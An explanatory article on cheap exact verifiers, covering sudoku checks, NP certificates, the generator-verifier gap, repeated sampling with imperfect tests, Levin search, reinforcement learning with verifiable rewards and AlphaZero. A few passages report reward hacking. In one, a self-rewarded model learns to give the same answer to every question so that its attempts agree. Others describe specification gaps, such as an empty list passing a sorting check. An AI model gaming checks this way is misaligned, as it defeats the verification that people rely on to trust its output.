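# Cheap exact verifiers in games, formal mathematics and code

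## What is a cheap exact verifier?

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but a completed grid takes seconds to check. Each row, column and three-by-three box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once, and the digits printed at the start must be unchanged. The checker doesn't need to be good at sudoku or know how the solver found the solution.

Many problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, and AI researchers have built systems that exploit this difference. One part of such a system proposes many answers, most of them wrong, and another part checks each answer automatically and keeps those that pass. These systems have surpassed the best human players at board games and found new mathematics. One popular explanation is that a program that only predicts plausible next steps can do better in a loop with a check than it could alone, because the check separates its lucky guesses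 from the rest. Judging that explanation requires knowing what a given check guarantees and how much good guessing contributed to the results.

### The basic terms

The *generator* is the part of a system that proposes candidates, such as chess moves, proof steps or whole programs. A *verifier* accepts or rejects a candidate. An *evaluator* is a verifier that returns a score instead of only yes or no. For example, Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. An evaluator for this problem would check that the eleven fit without overlapping and report the size of the outer hexagon, so that a system can compare valid packings.

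The *specification* is the written statement of what a candidate must satisfy, such as the sudoku rules above. A verifier is *exact* if it never accepts a candidate that does not satisfy the specification. An exact verifier may still reject good candidates, and a procedure that rejected everything would be exact but useless. Computer scientists therefore also ask for completeness, which means that the verifier accepts correct candidates. They usually call exactness soundness, though definitions differ in strictness. *Prover-verifier games improve* (2024) requires the verifier to reject every incorrect solution from adversarial generators of the same class of model as the helpful one. Full exactness requires the verifier to reject every wrong candidate, whatever produced it.

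A check is *cheap* if it takes far less work than finding a good candidate. The standard is relative, so a check that runs for a day can be cheap if the search would take a century. For some tasks, checking saves no work. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the obvious way to check the answer is to do the sum again. For other tasks, checking takes much longer than proposing an answer. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

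A check can be quick without being exact. Casting out nines, an old way to check a long sum, compares the remainders that the numbers leave when divided by nine. It takes much less effort than redoing the addition, but it misses any error that is a multiple of nine, including the common slip of swapping two digits. If wrong answers were scattered at random, about one in nine would pass. The share of wrong candidates that a verifier accepts is its *false acceptance rate*, which is zero for an exact verifier.

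People can also make a solution easier to check by doing some of the work beforehand. Wei's examples are the answer key for a mathematics competition and the test cases for a programming exercise, either of which replaces a slow reading of the solution with a quick comparison. Somebody still has to solve the problem once to write the answer key. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) add in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* that one can give the verifier tools that the generator lacks, such as the ability to run code.

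### Three questions inside the word "verified"

When people call a result verified, they may mean that the candidate has the stated property, that this property is the one they wanted, or that the candidate is the best possible. An exact verifier determines only whether the first is true.

Even that answer can mislead, because the stated property may be narrower than it sounds. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) distinguishes testing, which compares a program with its specification on finitely many inputs, from proof, which covers every possible input. A machine that runs fifty tests on a program may determine exactly whether it passes them, but passing them does not prove that the program is correct.

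The *specification gap* is the difference between what a specification requires and what its author wanted. For example, if the person writing a sudoku checker forgets the rule that the printed digits must stay in place, a single memorized valid grid will pass as the solution to every sudoku, even though the checker applies its other rules correctly. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software. A programmer wants a list sorted but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order.

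Part of their test collection consists of textbook programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification on all inputs. In 182 entries, the specification does not match the plain-English description, and the verifier passes all 182. The creators of those entries chose them to pass, so the figure does not measure how often such mismatches occur in practice, but it does show that a working verifier gives no warning of them.

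Careful human readers can also miss flaws in a specification. Lahiri reports one that GPT-4, a language model, wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it, because it never required the result to include every shared element. The user's request can also be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, and checking cannot reveal which one the user meant. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

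The same problem arises in mathematics. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public list. The proof was written in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof written in its formal language. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard answered that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was right. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result, and that Aristotle had proved this easier version. The proof was sound, but the original wording of the problem was flawed.

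Proving that a candidate is the best possible requires a different kind of evidence from checking the candidate itself, because the proof has to rule out every better alternative. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, and the University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* describes a team's attempt to solve it for 81,998 bars in South Korea. On 10 December 2024 the team sent the table of distances to Keld Helsgaun, who writes the standard software for finding good tours. Helsgaun had a tour within an hour and a better one, of length 15,386,177, the next day. Anyone with the table can check that this tour visits every bar and add up its length. Showing that no tour is shorter took three months and about 44 years of processor time. The team computed a lower bound, a number that no tour's length can fall below, and split the possible tours into smaller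 and smaller groups to raise the bound until it equalled the length of Helsgaun's tour.

### Certificates and the class NP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, has a precise version of this asymmetry. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes-answer has a short *certificate*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

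*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. A list of 300 names is a certificate, and checking it means looking up 44,850 pairs. According to the post, nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups of that size. The definition requires a certificate only when the answer is yes. A failed search for such a group does not by itself show that none exists. Likewise, for the Korean tour, the question "is there a round trip of at most this length?" has a certificate when the answer is yes, namely the trip. The 44 processor-years went into establishing a no answer.

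The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly as well as check quickly. The P versus NP problem is whether P and NP are the same class, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most people's experience of puzzles suggests that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations built from addition and multiplication, but as Computational Complexity explains, that result does not settle the original question.

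Builders of AI systems can mostly do without an answer to P versus NP, because the question concerns the worst cases as inputs grow without limit. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, or the classes could differ while ordinary software handles the cases people care about well. The hardness result for sudoku applies to the puzzle generalised to grids of any size, so it has little direct bearing on the fixed nine-by-nine version.

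A certificate can be an object, such as a tour or a list of names, or it can be a proof. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems on open mathematical problems, notes that most of these problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so their answer is not a checkable object. Even when the answer is an object, the group finds that checking is far from reliable, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some correct ones. It therefore requires formal proofs in Lean for its collection of conjectures, which extends automatic checking to any problem that can be stated in Lean.

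### The generator-verifier gap

The *generator-verifier gap* is the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to recognise one. Measuring it requires a particular generator, which in most recent work is a *language model*. This is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, and writes by repeatedly choosing a piece and adding it. Training gives the model a *learned prior*, a tendency to propose some candidate answers more often than others. *Search* means producing and comparing many candidates, guided by the prior and by earlier results.

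Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, define the gap by comparing two accuracies. Let $x$ be a problem, $y^*$ its correct answer and $\pi_\theta$ the model. The accuracy of a single attempt is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{gen}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)\right],$$

which is the share of problems, averaged over the model's random choices, that it gets right in one try. Now let the model make $n$ attempts and let a verifier $f$ pick one of them:

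$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ver}}(\theta, n) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(f(x, \{y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(n)}\}) = y^*\right)\right].$$

The gap is positive when $\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{ver}}(\theta, n) > \mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{gen}}(\theta)$.

In the number puzzle Countdown, which Simonds and colleagues use in their experiments, the task is to reach a target, say 19, from the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7. One solution is 7 × 3 − 2. A model may well fail on any single try, but a short program can calculate the value of each expression the model writes and pick one that hits the target, so together they succeed whenever at least one attempt is right. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is called *pass@k*, and no method of picking among the attempts can succeed more often.

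How much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one depends on the checker as well as the problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had language models grade their own answers and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers with good grades. On trivia questions it hardly rose. The largest of four Qwen-2 models got 41 percent right, and filtering changed that by less than one percentage point, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot recognise it either. On four-by-four sudokus the same model solved about 9 percent, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing on the sudokus, even though a few lines of ordinary code could have checked every grid without error.

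So far the verifier has only selected among the model's answers, leaving the model unchanged. Its verdicts can also change the learned prior through *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding the outcomes of its own attempts. In the simplest setting, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that these were easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers choose benchmarks they can score, as Wei more or less grants, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. Individual systems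 are a better test because we can see what the verifier and the generator each did.

### What the verifier checks in each case

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, relies on the rules of each game to determine which moves are legal and who has won a finished game, but the rules do not show whether a particular move was good.

AlphaProof, from the same company, writes proofs in Lean. The verifier is Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the program that checks every logical step to confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement. Whether that statement matches the mathematician's question depends on its *formalisation*, the translation from ordinary mathematical language into Lean.

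In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, a language model writes programs. An evaluator runs each program and scores the result, for instance by the size of a mathematical object the program constructs. The score establishes what that program achieved, but not whether another could do better.

When a language model writes code for everyday use, the verifier is usually a set of tests, which compare the program's output with the expected output on inputs chosen in advance. Passing the tests shows that the program behaves as expected on those inputs.

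## How can a guesser and a verifier together outdo the guesser?

A model that answers a question correctly once in 10,000 tries is of little use to someone who asks it once. But if a verifier can recognise the right answer, the model can keep guessing until an answer passes. How well the pair does depends on how often the model is right, how much compute each try takes and how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

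### The arithmetic of repeated guessing

Let $p$ be the chance that a single guess is right, and suppose that the guesses are independent. All of $k$ guesses fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

If each guess independently has a probability $p = 1/10{,}000$ of being correct, 10,000 guesses give a 63 percent chance of at least one correct guess. About 30,000 guesses give a 95 percent chance, and about 46,000 give 99 percent.

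On average the first right guess is number $1/p$. The system pays for every guess and every check along the way, so the expected cost of a success is

$$\frac{\text{cost of a guess}+\text{cost of a check}}{p}.$$

Suppose a guess costs a tenth of a cent and a check costs a hundredth of a cent. At $p = 1/10{,}000$, each success costs about 11 dollars. If a human expert had to read each candidate for 10 dollars, each success would cost about 100,000 dollars, so the check has to be cheap. But making an already cheap check cheaper gains little. A free check would save one dollar of the 11, while a generator ten times as likely to be right would save almost ten.

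The formula for pass@k applies to one problem at a time. Most collections mix easy problems with nearly impossible ones, so putting the average success rate into the formula gives a figure that is much too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. The model is right in 27 percent of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96 percent of them. The measured figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Adding a second model doesn't help much, since it tends to fail on the same problems. Mixing in guesses from Google's Gemma-7B gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the roughly 5 points expected if the two models failed independently.

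### What repeated sampling achieved

In July 2024 Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how far plain repetition goes. They drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem and counted the share of problems with at least one right answer, which they call coverage. To estimate coverage for smaller numbers of tries they reused the whole pile. If $C$ of $N$ samples for a problem are right, then $k$ samples drawn from the pile include a right one with probability

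$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k},$$

and averaging this over the problems gives pass@k for the collection.

Two of the collections contain programming tasks with tests. CodeContests has problems from programming competitions, and SWE-bench Lite has real bug reports from open-source software.

| Model | Problems | One try | Many tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 tries) |
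| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 tries) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 tries) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 tries) |

With many tries, a weaker model overtook the best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time, which solved 43 percent of the problems. Repeated tries could also cost less. Five tries per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for about 11 dollars in total, while one try per problem with GPT-4o, a much stronger model in 2024, solved 24 percent for 39 dollars.

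The Pythia models show the limit of repeated guessing. They were small, older models, and Brown and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too little code. After 10,000 failures on a problem, $p$, the chance that a single try succeeds, is probably below about 1 in 3,300. It may not be zero, but the difference hardly matters to anyone limited to 10,000 tries.

The MATH problems give the clearest evidence of what the verifier contributes. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9 percent of them with 100 samples per problem, and to 98.4 percent with 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answers without the answer key, by taking the most common answer or by scoring the candidates with another neural network. The best of these methods solved 40.5 percent of the problems with 100 samples and 41.4 percent with 10,000, so it still failed on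 most problems even though a right answer was almost always among the samples.

The answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama's correct solutions to easier, grade-school problems and judged the reasoning sound in over 90 percent of them. That is reassuring about Llama, but it is little evidence about Pythia-160M, which is so small that many of its correct answers on MATH were presumably lucky guesses.

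### When the verifier makes mistakes

So far every accepted answer has been right. Now let the verifier accept a wrong answer with probability $f$, its false acceptance rate, while still accepting every right one. Of all the guesses, a share $p$ are right and pass, and a share $(1-p)f$ are wrong and pass. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

| Chance that a guess is right | $f = 1/100$ | $f = 1/10{,}000$ | $f = 1/1{,}000{,}000$ |
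|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 92% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1/10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

A check that wrongly passes one bad answer in a hundred is quite good for a generator that is right one time in ten, but nearly useless for one that is right one time in 10,000, because about a hundred wrong answers get through for every right one. The accepted answers are mostly right only if $f$, the fraction of wrong answers that the check passes, is smaller than $p$, the fraction of the generator's answers that are right. Harder problems have a smaller $p$, so they require a stricter verifier. Only an exact verifier, with $f = 0$, works at every level of difficulty.

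More guessing cannot repair this. If a system makes $N$ guesses and submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that it submits a right answer with probability

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = p+(1-p)f .$$

The part in brackets is the chance that anything passes, and $p/s$ is the share of accepted answers that are right. With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $f = 1/100$, there is a 95 percent chance that something passes within 300 guesses, so the search appears to succeed quickly, but the accepted answer is wrong 99 times in 100.

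In a short search, a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong guesses can do little harm. Iyengar proves that wrong acceptances lower the success rate by at most $Nf$, where $N$ is the number of guesses and $f$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong guess. With ten guesses and $f = 1/1{,}000$, the loss is at most one percentage point. With 10,000 guesses, $Nf$ is 10, so the bound is uninformative because a success rate can't fall by more than 1.

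Rejecting a right answer does less harm than accepting a wrong one, as long as more guesses follow. A verifier that rejects half of the right answers only doubles the number of guesses needed. But if there is only one guess, no later guess can make up for a wrong rejection. On SWE-bench Verified, another collection of software bugs, Iyengar found that filtering one attempt per bug through a language-model judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent.

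Repeating a weak check can make it strict if the checks err independently. Two independent checks that each pass one wrong answer in 100 would together pass only one in 10,000. But checkers of the same kind tend to make the same mistakes. When eight language models judged about 11,000 wrong answers to MATH problems, a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the models.

### Resampling with imperfect tests

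This arithmetic shows a weakness in the experiments on SWE-bench and CodeContests. The same tests selected the programs and graded them, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success. (Brown and colleagues also used a set of Lean problems, which avoid this weakness because Lean checks the whole proof.) In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used different tests for selection and grading. They selected programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct with much larger sets of tests that other researchers had written for the same exercises. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per exercise for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP.

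The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. No amount of resampling could bring those models level with GPT-4o, because the additional programs that passed would be wrong just as often.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts to allow. They awarded one point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and gave nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they tested, even though they ignored the cost of computing. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was to make no attempts.

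The fifth attempt is riskier than the first, even though the model doesn't remember its failures, because the exercises left by then are mostly hard. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of exercise, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. The model is right 87 percent of the time on easy exercises, which make up 58 percent of the total, and 13 percent of the time on hard ones. A quarter of the wrong programs pass the tests. These figures imply that a program that passes on the first attempt is correct about 84 percent of the time. Most easy exercises end there. An exercise that reaches the second attempt is probably hard, so a program that passes then is correct only 58 percent of the time, and one that passes on the third attempt 42 percent.

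Iyengar's follow-up in October 2026 found that tests wrongly pass a larger share of a strong model's incorrect programs than of a weak model's. On HumanEval, this false acceptance rate rose from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but they are presumably subtler and harder for a few tests to catch. A rate measured on one generator is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. This finding is compatible with that of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted. If a weak model is right 5 percent of the time and a strong one 90 percent, then at the two rates above, 78 percent of the weak model's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97 percent of the strong model's.

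### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method of searching with an exact verifier that is almost as fast as the best possible program for any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract and preferred another result from the same work, but let Levin include the optimality result.

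*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running every possible program at once and giving a program that is $\ell$ bits long a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computer's time. The programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps the fractions from adding up to more than one. The method checks each candidate a program outputs and stops at the first that passes. Most programs output rubbish, so the method depends on a fast and exact check.

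Now take the best program for the problem, $A$, of length $\ell(A)$, and let $T_A(x)$ be the time it needs to solve the instance $x$ and have its answer checked. It receives a fraction $2^{-\ell(A)}$ of the total, so it finishes by the time the whole search has used

$$2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x).$$

Nobody has to know what $A$ is. The search is optimal in the sense that the factor $2^{\ell(A)}$ does not depend on the size of the instance. The bound has the same form as the formula above for the work needed per success, with $2^{-\ell(A)}$ in place of $p$. *The New AI* gives the bound in this form, as the running time of the best program divided by the program's prior probability.

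The factor can be too large for the search to be practical. For a program of 200 bits, or 25 characters, it is $2^{200}$, which is about $10^{60}$. If that program took a microsecond, the search could take about $10^{54}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Hutter constructed a method that is at most about five times slower than the best provably correct program, but only after an enormous fixed start-up time.

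Levin doubts that such constants have to be huge. He argues that human brains evolved for life in the trees and yet can prove theorems, so they must contain some efficient and quite general way of guessing. Every unnecessary bit in a program's description doubles the search time, so a method like this would need a very concise language for describing ideas. He presents this as a feeling and leaves the formal question open. Mathematicians also study for years before they approach a theorem, which may account for much of the difference.

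Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, make that idea precise. They credit Ray Solomonoff, another pioneer of the theory, with the observation that a solver with experience can reuse parts of earlier solutions, which makes the next useful program shorter to describe. They prove that the greatest speed-up available from training data $D$ on a task with solution $h$ satisfies

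$$\log(\text{speed-up}) = I(h:D),$$

where $I(h:D)$ is the information that the data and the solution share, in the sense of how much knowing one shortens the description of the other. Measured in bits, each shared bit halves the search, and 20 of them make it a million times faster. The theorem limits what training can achieve and does not measure what any actual model has learned. It also has an awkward companion: a system with unlimited time needs no learning, because brute force will do.

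A language model is a learned prior of this sort. Typing at random on a keyboard with 64 characters would produce a particular 300-character answer with probability $2^{-1800}$. If a trained model produces it once in 10,000 tries, the prior has supplied all but about 13 of those 1,800 bits, and repeated sampling only has to supply the rest. Without the prior, sampling would never produce a right answer for a verifier to accept. But a trained model lacks the guarantee of Levin's search, which gives every program some share of the time. The model can make a right answer so unlikely that sampling practically never produces it, as happened with Pythia on CodeContests.

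### Training the generator on what passes

A system can improve the prior itself by searching, keeping the guesses that pass, training the generator on them and searching again. If training raises $p$ from 1/10,000 to 1/100 on some kind of problem, solving one takes a hundredth as much compute, and the system can solve problems that previously required too much.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applies a version of this loop, called expert iteration, to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The "apprentice" is a neural network that proposes moves quickly. The "expert" is a slow search that simulates thousands of continuations before it picks a move. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from those positions, and a new apprentice learns to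 predict the expert's choices. The expert uses this new apprentice in the next round to choose which moves to explore. The expert's choices are not proven to be good moves. The exact check comes at the end of a simulated game, when the rules of Hex determine who has won.

Before running the full loop, Anthony and colleagues trained an apprentice to imitate a plain search with 10,000 simulations per move. The apprentice alone played about as well as that search, but a search guided by the apprentice beat the plain one in 97 percent of games. Consulting the apprentice roughly halved the search's speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations let it win only 56 percent of games against the original version. Here, a better prior improved play far more than a longer search did. The final program, which learned without human games, beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. AlphaZero uses the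 same kind of training loop.

For language models, the current form of the loop is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the name came with a training recipe called Tülu 3, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a verifier gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. A common method then computes for each answer

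$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it gets about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from them. At $p = 1/10{,}000$, fewer than one group in a thousand would contain a right answer. The training therefore works mainly on problems that the model can already solve now and then, which leaves open whether it adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

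Random mistakes by the verifier do less damage in training than in a search for a single answer, because they partly cancel over thousands of training examples, whereas one false acceptance can end a search with the wrong result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on MBPP exercises and, with a set probability, inverted every test result for a whole group of answers. With up to 20 percent of groups inverted, the trained model scored within about one percentage point of a model trained on clean results. At 30 percent the loss was about two points, and from 40 percent it was large. If a share $q$ of groups is inverted, the average training signal shrinks to $1-2q$ of its normal size but still points in the right direction as long as $q$ is below one half. The study measured results on only 90 exercises, and its margins of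 error allow for losses of nearly three points at 20 percent.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so the model had no pattern to learn. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their number. Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin its progress, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

Shafayat and colleagues trained a model without an outside verifier, rewarding it for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts at a mathematics problem. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers, and at its best it was roughly twice as accurate as before training. On the hardest of three training sets, its accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, while the model trained on the true answers kept improving. The self-rewarded model had learned to give almost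 the same final answer to every question, which made its attempts agree whether or not they were correct.

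## How did AlphaZero surpass human players knowing only the rules?

Like the self-rewarded language model, AlphaZero trains only on its own output, which is millions of games it plays against itself. But the rules determine who won each game regardless of what the program predicted, so its training depends on something outside the program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported the full results in *Science*.

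### The network and the search

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position $s$ and outputs two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The *policy* $\mathbf{p}$, the program's learned prior, gives each move a probability. The *value* $v$ estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win). The network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, start out random, so the untrained program plays more or less at random.

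The program uses the network to guide a *Monte Carlo tree search* rather than just playing the move with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search includes the value in the running average of every move on the path, reversing its sign for the opponent's moves. If a simulation reaches the end of the game, the search uses the real result instead of the network's estimate.

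At each position on the way, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, $P(s,a)$ is its probability under the policy, $N(s)$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and $N(s,a)$ is the number that chose this move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the settings for $c$, which starts at 1.25 and is still below 1.3 after 800 simulations. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates as likely and the search has neglected. (AlphaProof uses a modified version of this search to find proofs.)

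Suppose a chess player can capture a pawn (A), castle (B) or push a pawn (C), and the policy gives these moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The capture looks natural but loses a knight two moves later. The example follows AlphaZero's published pseudocode, which erenon (2018) reposted in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*. The pseudocode uses values from 0 (loss) to 1 (win) and gives an untried move a value of 0. All three moves are tied at a score of zero before the first simulation, so suppose the search starts with A.

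| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.13 | A | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 | A | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.22 | B | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 1.08 | 0.25 | B | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.28 | B | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.31 | B | 0.65 |

The second and third simulations go deeper into the line after the capture and reveal the problem with it, so the average for A drops to 0.27 and B overtakes it. After seven simulations, A has three visits and B has four, although the policy gave A twice the probability of B. The score of C rises slowly as the total number of simulations grows, so the search will eventually visit it too. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

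### Training on the search and the result

During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every move of every game. It stores each position with two targets: the share of visits that each move received, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the final result of the game, $z$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

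The first term is large when the value estimate was far from the actual result. The second is large when the policy differs from the search. In the example, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is 0.43 for A, 0.57 for B and 0 for C. The second term is then 0.91 for the current policy, and would fall to 0.68 if the policy matched the search. The last term keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches, as in the loop Anthony and colleagues used for Hex. To keep the games varied, the program adds random noise to the policy at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves of a game it chooses moves in proportion to how often the search visited them.

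Exact results are rare in this process. A game of 100 moves, counting both sides, takes about 80,000 simulations and yields one final result. Some simulations near the end of a game also reach a finished position that can be scored from the rules, but most values in the search are the network's own estimates. Scoring a finished game takes so little computation that the chess version could train on the results of 44 million games.

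Training took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. It was this fast because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, played the training games at the same time. A single chip would have taken about five years to play the chess games. AlphaZero used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

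### The matches

AlphaZero played the champion programs Stockfish at chess and Elmo at shogi. It played Go against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned from self-play alone.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

AlphaZero won about 26 chess games for each one it lost, but most games were draws, so it took only 57 percent of the points. That score corresponds to a lead of roughly 50 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

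The 2017 preprint reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, but people criticised the match conditions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. For instance, each program had a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions. In the 2018 match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, both by wide margins.

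### How much does the search contribute?

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second in chess, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time and so examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero* that a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands of positions and a conventional chess program tens of millions. These figures measure how selective the search is but are a poor guide to how much computation it takes. AlphaZero evaluated each position with a large neural network running on four TPUs, whereas Stockfish used a fast handmade formula on ordinary processors.

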